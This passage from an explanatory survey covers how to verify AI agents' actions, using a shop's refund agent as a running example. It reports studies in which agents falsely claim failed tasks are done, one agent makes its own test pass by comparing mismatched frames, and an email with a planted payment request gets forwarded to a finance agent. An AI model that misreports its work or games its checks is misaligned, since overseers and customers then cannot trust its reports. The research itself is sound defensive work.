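- It did the work on the wrong device or in the wrong place.
- The result exists but has a wrong value.
- The agent never confirmed that the result was saved.
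- Some of the devices ended in the right state and others didn't.

The check should only read records, so that running it twice does no harm. It should be able to return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false". A new refund may take a few minutes to appear in the payment company's records, and a check that returned "false" in the meantime could prompt a second refund. It should return "unknown" instead, and the program should then wait, check again, and eventually ask a clerk if the result is still unknown.

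*Verified Tool Calls* tested this in a simulation with 25 runs per setting. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest rate of injected faults, an agent that only retried after errors completed the task in 64% of runs, while an agent that checked the recorded state first completed it in all of them. The second agent also had idempotency keys, so the difference can't be attributed to the check alone. In a separate comparison, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as one that did both.

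No program can work out these conditions from a tool's description alone, so someone who knows the shop has to write them and may get them wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of the programs that score simulated robot tasks, distinguishes phantom successes, which credit work that doesn't fulfil the instruction, from silent failures, which reject work that does. The shop's draft could produce both. If the customer's card has expired and a clerk sends her a bank transfer instead, the check fails a case that is properly closed. If the courier cancels the booking an hour later, the check has already passed the case. Running the draft on a few dozen cases that clerks have already judged would expose many such errors before anyone relies on it.

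### Reports of success from failed tasks

A *false success* is an agent's report that a task is done when the recorded state shows that it is not. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes in 9,876 conversations from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, with models from eight families. The benchmark compares the final records with the correct ones, regardless of what the agent wrote. Advani then sorted the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Human readers agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time on a sample of 200.

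| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

False successes made up about 6% of all conversations. Their share of failures varied widely between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

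Letting a second party check the state may prevent most false successes, which would explain the telecom figure. In the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change the records, but in telecom the simulated user can also check the state. A customer who can see that her phone still has no signal is hard to persuade that the problem is solved. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, which seems right because telecom is the only domain of this kind in the data, it had just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways.

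The rate was even higher in an older set of runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and web apps, where agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs for which they explicitly recorded a result. Those agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so the number is mainly of historical interest.

In Advani's tests, models that judged an agent's conversations were only modestly better than chance at spotting false claims of success. Advani tried five judges with five different prompts and scored them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, scored 0.64, and giving it the full task specification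 didn't help.

The judges apparently took confident wording as evidence of completion. They were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success. All five judges are old models, and a current one may well do better. But any such judge has to infer the final state from a transcript, while a query to the payment database returns it.

A much cheaper program that learned which words and word pairs go with false success reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When it flagged a tenth of the conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were wrong, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it on retail ones, or the reverse. For the kinds of request that have no postcondition yet, the shop could use such a program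 to decide which conversations a clerk reads first, but the program shouldn't close cases.

### Why checking each action helped so little

If agents misjudge whole tasks, one remedy is to check every action and tell the agent when one fails. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried this with robots in *RUIBench*. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Astra), 30 simulated tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or building a toy house from a picture. Each agent had to decide when it was finished, and a separate program scored the result from the recorded movements.

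Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. About a quarter of all the success claims were false.

The agent had often already received images that showed it had failed. On 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a fresh model only the last camera images the agent had received. The fresh model recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the fresh model was the same model that had made the claim. The agents had also made most of the claims without looking at the scene again. These detection rates don't measure how often the fresh model would reject finished work, but they are much more encouraging than Advani's results for judges that read the whole conversation.

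Bai and colleagues then added checks on each grasp and each placement. The checks were fairly accurate, agreeing with human labels 88.6% of the time. In one version the system reported failed actions to the agent, and in another it also retried them automatically. Each version ran 60 times:

| Checks on actions | Tasks completed | Failed tasks reported as done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
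| Report failures | 44 | 13 of 16 (81.2%) |
| Report and retry | 40 | 15 of 20 (75.0%) |

The number of false reports hardly changed, although the percentages in the last column suggest improvement. The share in the last row fell only because more tasks failed. Of 32 automatic corrections, two rescued a failed grasp. Checks on single grasps also cannot detect when an agent grasps and places every block correctly but builds the wrong house.

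The rate of false claims depends heavily on the agent and the setting. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, three agents claimed success on 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. Some attempts hit a budget limit before the agent could report anything, which lowers these rates. A shop can't assume its agent will match the rate in any of these studies, so it has to compare the agent's reports with its own records.

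### A finish check that ignores the agent's account

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for desktop work with a built-in check on whole tasks. When the main agent declares the task finished, a second model starts with the user's original instruction and access to the machine. It can read files, application data and web pages, but can't use the file editor to change them. It never receives the main agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing, so a persuasive account can't mislead it. It also has no answer key. If it finds a gap, the main agent goes back to work, up to three times.

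In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar's own data file contained only eight, so the check rejected the result. Under the check's rules, a side file made by the agent doesn't count as evidence.

On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks, the agent completed 26.9% with the check and 23.1% without it. The difference is four tasks, so chance may explain part of it. Eight of the check's nine final rejections were correct, but it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it.

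Yang and colleagues explain that the check is good at catching structural faults, such as a missing or unsaved file, but poor at catching wrong values, because a second model that works from the same documents and interprets the instruction the same way tends to reach the same wrong answer. They judged that a structural check could have caught only 14 of the 68. At the shop, a check like this would probably catch a missing courier booking. It might well accept a $50 refund for a $40 kettle if it took the price from the product page, as the agent had. The shop's postcondition avoids this error because it specifies which price to use.

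Agents that write their own tests run into the same problem. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 45 difficult command-line tasks that the model Kimi K3 had failed. The agent finished 35 of them with a report, and in every report it claimed to have verified all the requirements. One task was to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. The agent had no reference image, so it built its own model to compare against. When a mismatch remained, it made the mismatch disappear by comparing frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the real output. The official test found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

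The harness in those runs prompted the agent to recheck every requirement before finishing. In the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues compared closely, this prompt never decided the outcome, because the agent repeated the test it had already passed. Reminders are easy to add, but the agent needs a different source of evidence.

Sometimes the recorded state is one click away. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that had to return an item bought on Amazon. It submitted the return, received a success message that the researchers had forged in the network response, and declared the task finished without opening the order's status page. When the researchers interfered with the site, four of the study's six text-based agents declared nearly every run complete, though between 54% and 85% of those runs had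 failed.

### Giving the agent the result of the check

So far, the check has protected the shop from errors in the agent's report. The shop can also give the agent the check's result so that the agent reports correctly. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect by running the same tasks with and without this result. In these tasks, the tool sometimes reported success when nothing had changed, or failure when the change had gone through.

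Across 144 matched pairs of runs, verification reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it, but it did not improve because it already reported cautiously and avoided the wrong claims the test was designed to provoke.

Wang introduced every fault deliberately, so these numbers don't measure how often a shop's agent would benefit. A team that uses a cautious model might reasonably skip giving it the evidence. I would be more hesitant to drop the check itself, because the courier is still unbooked even when the model's report is cautious.

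Wang also distinguishes whether the requested state came about from whether the agent acted correctly under the task's policy, which can mean refusing. A simple postcondition treats these as the same question. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 40 under a 30-day policy. The agent should refuse the refund, mark the case as refused, and tell her why. A postcondition that requires a refund would count this as a failure, and an agent told to retry might look for a way around the deadline. The shop should therefore write down each acceptable outcome, including refusals.

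### When the final state is right and the rules were broken

Checking the final state can also lead to the opposite error, passing a run in which the agent broke a rule. An agent might refund $600 for an oven without getting the manager's approval, which the shop requires. The manager might well have agreed, and in that case the final payment records would look as they should.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases among runs that τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, had scored as successes. They asked four questions about the procedure:

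- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly to the customer?
- Did it do what it told the customer it had done?
- Did it report prices, dates and other data as the tools had returned them?

Two more questions checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered what she asked. A run had to pass all six questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes on the ordinary score failed at least one, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, GPT-5's success rate dropped from 79% to 58% and Mistral Large 3's from 68% to 16%. Mistral Large 3 ranked above Kimi K2 Thinking on the ordinary score but below it on the stricter one.

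These numbers depend on GPT-5's judgment, because it graded all the runs, including its own. It had the policy, the expected answer and the full transcript. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 94% of them. Their check supports the flags well, but it can't reveal violations that GPT-5 missed. They also found faults in the benchmark. In some runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action but still got credit.

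The headline range also counts serious and minor violations together. In the airline runs, actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of the errors, depending on the model. Many of the other errors were misstatements, such as describing the refund rules incorrectly. A customer who is told the wrong deadline can fairly complain, even though her refund was correct.

A correct final state doesn't establish that the agent followed the rules. The shop can check some rules by making the procedure leave a record. If the manager's approval is stored as a timestamped row, the postcondition can require that the approval came before the payment. For rules about what the agent tells customers, somebody has to read the conversation, or a monitor has to catch the violation during the run.

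### Checks between the steps

A final check finds a mistake late, and on a long task there are many chances to make one. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that all 50 are right is

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 60.5%.

Now suppose a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of a correct run rises to

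0.998<sup>50</sup> ≈ 90.5%.

With *n* steps, an error rate *e* per step and a share *r* of errors that the checks repair, the chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

Repairing errors matters as much as catching them. In RUIBench, two of 32 corrections worked. If checks caught 80% of errors and repaired them at that rate, the chance of a correct run would be about 62%, hardly better than with no checks. The checks would still be useful, because in a further 28% of runs they would have caught every remaining error, and the agent could stop and hand the case to a person.

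The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. Real errors tend to cluster. If half the tasks never go wrong and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average is still 1%, but about 68% of runs succeed without any checks. Clustering can also make the checks less useful. A check that misses an error once will probably miss the same error later in the run, and a wrong result that passes one check becomes the input to the next step.

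In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) ran a small pilot of lightweight checks between an agent's steps. The agent used a small 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions that each required four linked lookups. Ordinary code checked, for example, that an answer wasn't empty, wasn't an error message and was of the right type, such as a person when the question began with "who". The agent tried again after a rejection, but after a fixed number of rejections it gave up and reported which check it had failed.

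The plain agent gave no answer in any of its ten runs. Five runs hit a limit of 12 steps. In the other five, which had no limit, the agent repeated the same tool call until the model's provider refused further requests. With the checks, the agent answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. Across the whole study, code-based checks produced eight of the nine corrections without extra model calls for checking, and a model acting as judge produced the ninth.

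This is thin evidence. The ten runs were two passes over the same five questions, and the checked agent's second pass reproduced its first exactly, so in effect it answered four questions out of five. The checked agent also had loop controls that the plain one lacked, including one that stopped it from repeating an action. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone may have prevented the endless repetition. The whole pilot included 47 runs, too few for any statistical test.

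One of its failures shows how errors spread. The agent had to find the son of a navigator, whom it had to identify from another man's birthplace. It got the birthplace right but picked the wrong person at the second step, which led it to return James Cook at the third. Every check passed because each answer was of the right type and appeared in a document the agent had retrieved. Afoud and Wu propose, but haven't built, a check that compares one step with the next. It would have detected that the second step produced a person where the third needed a region.

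Preventing the mistaken refund on order 4471 requires the same kind of comparison before the payment, because a postcondition would detect the mistake only after the stranger had the $40.

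## Chains of agents run by different organisations

The shop could discover the missing courier collection because its own program could read the courier's bookings. Suppose the courier offers its own agent, and the shop's agent asks it to arrange the collection. The courier chooses that agent's model, tools and permissions. The shop can check what its own agent sends and what comes back, but it can't put a gateway in front of the courier's tools or find out whether the courier passed the job to a third company. The courier also doesn't have the customer's complaint or the shop's refund policy.

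Limits can also disappear when one agent describes a job to another. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The agent forwards the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user wanted only a summary. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

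### What has to travel with an $847 charge

In another of their examples, a user asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a limit of $1,500. The assistant hands the job to a booking agent, which finds a fare of $847 and asks a payment service to charge the user's card. In the original example, one company operates both agents. We assume instead that a travel agency runs the booking agent, which makes the problem harder.

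If the payment service receives only a valid key, a card and an amount, it can't determine whether the user authorised this charge. It needs several other facts with the request:

| What travels with the request | In this example | What the payment service can check |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of parties | User, operator, assistant, booking agent | Whether the request began with someone who may use the card |
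| The operation and its details | Charge $847 to the user's stored card, for the airline | The amount, the card and the payee |
| The permission | One flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, up to $1,500 | Whether the charge is within the limits |
| The timing | The session began three minutes ago, with no earlier payment | Whether the permission is still current and unused |
| The evidence | The user's request, the record of the handover and the search results | Whether the charge follows from the request |

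The spending limit alone is a weak check, since a $1,400 fare would also pass. Checking that $847 is the cheapest fare relies on search results from the booking agent, which is the agent the check is meant to constrain. A signed quote from the airline could prove that the fare is real, but not that every other airline charges more.

Surapani and colleagues found that existing mechanisms cover only part of the table. The booking agent can prove its identity, and its token can include a maximum amount. They found no standard way to trace the chain back to the user, or to withdraw the payment permission if she cancels halfway through.

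Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, comes close when only one agent does the shopping. Under its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present signs a set of limits in advance, naming the one agent that may use them. The agent later signs a specific purchase and presents both documents. The merchant must check the purchase against the limits, and the company that supplies the payment credential must check the payment. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes limits on the amount, the total budget, the payee and the payment method. But AP2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another outside its scope, so it doesn't cover the handover to the travel agency.

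Valid signatures also don't guarantee a good purchase. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Mandate* that an attacker can manipulate what the agent reads before anyone signs. For example, a false listing that hides the cheaper fares could lead to a correctly signed charge of $1,400. The researchers had to build their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2.

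Visa, Mastercard and Ant International began developing common standards in September 2026 for the narrower problem of recognising agents, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent*. Each company is keeping its own approval and risk controls. The standards would help identify the parties in a chain, but not the limits of a particular task.

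### Narrowing authority at each step

Each agent in a chain should receive no more authority than its part of the job requires. For the flight, the permissions might narrow like this:

1. The user lets the assistant buy one ticket to Tokyo for next Tuesday, for up to $1,500. The assistant can also read her calendar.
2. The assistant lets the booking agent search for fares and buy that ticket, but gives it no access to the calendar and forbids it to pass the job on.
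3. The booking agent sends the payment service a permission for one charge of $847 to one airline, which expires in ten minutes.

If *A*(*P*) is again the set of calls that permission *P* allows, the rule is

*A*(*P*<sub>3</sub>) ⊆ *A*(*P*<sub>2</sub>) ⊆ *A*(*P*<sub>1</sub>).

*AgentCap* (2026) enforces this with a chain of signed tokens. An agent that delegates part of its authority signs a new token with limits at least as tight as its own. The verifier works back from the newest token to the first. At each step it checks the signature, compares the limits with those of the parent token, and confirms that nobody has revoked the permission. It never relies on an earlier result. If the user cancels her trip before the verifier checks the charge, the charge fails, even though she dealt only with the assistant.

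These checks need not add much data or delay. *AIP* (2026), a similar design that works across MCP and other agent protocols, adds 340 to 380 bytes for each delegation, and its simplest tokens take less than 0.2 milliseconds to verify. It rejected all 600 attacks in its tests.

Agreeing on what the permissions mean is harder. According to *AI Identity* (2026), services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions from different steps of a chain. If the assistant's token permits "travel.purchase" and the travel agency's token permits "booking:create", software can't determine which is narrower. A single company can define its own terms, but the companies in a chain have to agree on them.

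As with the shared budget, narrowing each permission also doesn't limit their total, so two booking agents allowed $1,500 each could together spend $3,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this with a system that reserves each amount against an overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. This works only if every branch of the chain has to use the same running total, so the companies must agree on who keeps it.

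### A credential without a task

Surapani and colleagues compare three arrangements. The first is an MCP tool server that uses OAuth within one organisation. The second is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service in which each agent runs under a role with fixed permissions. In the third, an agent in one organisation delegates to an agent in another through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for sending tasks between agents. The organisations share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or log. This arrangement is illustrative, because Surapani and colleagues found no documented system of this kind.

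| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call traces back through a verified chain | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Delegation is explicit and bounded | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Authority narrows at each step | None | None | None |
| The task limits cumulative use of information | None | None | None |
| Permissions expire and can be revoked | Substantial | Substantial | None |
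| An independent control checks every call | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Audit records resist tampering | Partial | Substantial | None |

The ratings come from specifications and documentation, not from tests of running systems.

Surapani and colleagues attribute the failures in narrowing authority and in tracing calls across organisations to components passing on a credential but not a task. When one Bedrock agent calls another, the second runs under the role's permissions, not a narrower version of what the user delegated. If the role may charge cards, the $847 charge for Tokyo and a charge that nobody requested both arrive with a valid credential. Bedrock is rated "substantial" for tracing calls, but its records trace them to the role and omit the human user.

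The ratings in the column for two organisations are probably too low. They follow largely from the assumption that the organisations share nothing, and two companies that agreed on a token format would do better. The rating of "none" for independent checks is also too low, because each side still enforces its own rules. For example, a payment company can refuse to refund more than the original charge without help from the shop. But the two sides have no way to make a decision that needs facts from both.

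For requests between agents, Surapani and colleagues recommend verifying the caller and the intended recipient, narrowing the permission at each step, and keeping logs that the parties can link later. The receiving agent should also apply its own policy before it accepts a task and again before it uses a tool. For example, the courier's agent should refuse a collection from an address the courier doesn't serve, even if the shop's request is properly signed.

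### Harmless facts that add up

None of the three arrangements limits what an agent can learn by combining facts from several permitted requests. Suppose the shop gives the courier the customer's address, and a travel agency gives an insurer the dates of her holiday. The courier and the insurer use the same subcontractor, whose agent can now work out when her house will be empty. Each company shared only what its task required, and none of their logs contains both facts.

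Surapani and colleagues also rated ten families of security mechanisms and found that none covers more than part of this problem. It is harder than limiting spending, which only requires adding up the charges, because two facts together can reveal much more than either does alone. Source labels can record which documents contributed to a message, but not what a reader could infer from it. The shop's labels also have no effect once the data reaches a company that doesn't enforce them. The most reliable precaution is to send less data. For instance, the courier needs an address and a collection time, but not the reason for the refund.

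### Why agents overstate their abilities

An agent can have the right permissions and still do its job badly. MCP and A2A let agents advertise skills, but with no field for how often a skill works. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, by Mittal, gives the example of a planning agent that hires another agent to summarise a contract's clauses on who must compensate whom. The hired agent runs on a cheap model and returns a fluent summary that gets the parties wrong. No error appears, so the planning agent uses the summary.

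Mittal compares this to a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's account of markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half of all agents succeed 92% of the time and the other half 55%, and all of them advertise the same skill. A caller that can't tell them apart can expect only the average success rate, 73.5%, and has no reason to pay any of them more. Providers that spend money to reach 92% therefore stop investing or leave, and the average falls towards 55%.

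The proposed remedy is a shared layer above the agent protocols, with three parts:

- **Evidence:** an agent publishes its success rate on a named test, along with the model version and an expiry date.
- **Screening:** a caller first sends a task whose answer it already knows, or relies on an outside evaluator that publishes repeatable tests.
- **Reputation:** callers record how jobs turned out, and old evidence expires when a provider changes its model.

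These measures work if they make overclaiming unprofitable. Let *g* be the gain from passing as a reliable agent, *c*<sub>H</sub> the cost to a reliable agent of proving its quality, and *c* the extra cost to an unreliable agent of faking that proof. Mittal proves that the two kinds of agent can be told apart in equilibrium exactly when

*c*<sub>H</sub> ≤ *g* and *c* > *g* − *c*<sub>H</sub>.

If a good reputation is worth $10 per job and a reliable agent spends $2 to prove itself, faking the proof must cost over $8 more than that to be unprofitable. Reputation raises the cost of faking because an agent that gets caught also loses future work.

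In a simulation with the 92% and 55% agents, reliability fell to 55% without the layer and stayed near 92% when *c* was 1.5 times *g*. The simulation used no language models, and Mittal chose all the success rates and costs. It therefore illustrates the mathematics but doesn't show how well the layer would work in practice.

The proof also assumes that providers know their own quality, but Mittal is especially concerned about agents that sincerely misjudge themselves. The threat of a penalty can't deter a provider that doesn't know it is overclaiming. A test with known answers could still expose it, so screening seems more useful than penalties here. But screening requires someone who can write a suitable test, and a provider can escape a bad reputation if it is able to return under a new name.

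Because of the end-to-end argument, Mittal doesn't expect even a good reputation system to establish that a particular answer is correct. If the courier's agent arranges 92% of collections correctly, the shop can learn from its reputation to expect about eight failures in a hundred, but not which collections will fail. The shop still has to check each collection, preferably against a record that the courier's agent didn't write, such as a scan made when the kettle arrives at the shop's warehouse.

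### What a negotiation proxy can enforce

Some rules for conversations between agents don't depend on whether anyone is competent or honest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes a proxy that checks messages between two negotiating agents. Each offer must have the next turn number, the proposed shares can't add up to more than the whole, and nobody can move the deadline. In an auction, sealed bids may go only to the auctioneer. The proxy returns any message that breaks one of these rules. It flags valid but suspicious messages, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one, but still forwards them.

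In their main test, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A twice as much as B, and the other had the opposite preference. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, or 75% of the best total. Each row covers 30 negotiations:

| Model | Rules | Agreements recorded | Average share of the best total, when agreed | Standard deviation |
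|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| | Fixed format and proxy | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| | Fixed format and proxy | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The fixed format produced agreement every time, even without the proxy. The improvement over free conversation is smaller than it looks, because two of the three apparent failures in Llama 3.1's free conversations were agreements that the scoring software missed. The proxy made the results more consistent but hardly changed the average. The agents often reached valid agreements that were little better than an even split.

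An auction showed more clearly what the proxy misses. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, an agent can never do better than by bidding its true value. The agent with the highest value won every time with both models. It bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout but only once with Llama 3.1, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors did no harm because the nearest rival valued the item at only 65. If a rival had bid 80, the agent would have lost the item by bidding 75 instead of 90. The proxy could not correct these bids because they followed the format and it had no access to the agents' private valuations.

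Both models are small and old, so newer ones may bargain much better. Albayaydh and Zhao also had three agents try to divide up five jobs. Only one of 24 attempts succeeded, and the researchers ran out of computing quota before they could test the proxy on this task.

They acknowledge that the proxy can't detect manipulation in messages that follow the rules. If the shop's agent negotiated a collection with the courier's agent, the proxy could reject an offer that arrived after the deadline. But it would forward a valid offer to collect the kettle for $30, even if the shop's contract with the courier set the price at $12. The shop could catch that by comparing the offer with its contract before its agent accepted. If the courier's agent falsely claimed that no van was free until next week, though, neither the proxy nor the shop would have the records to disprove it.
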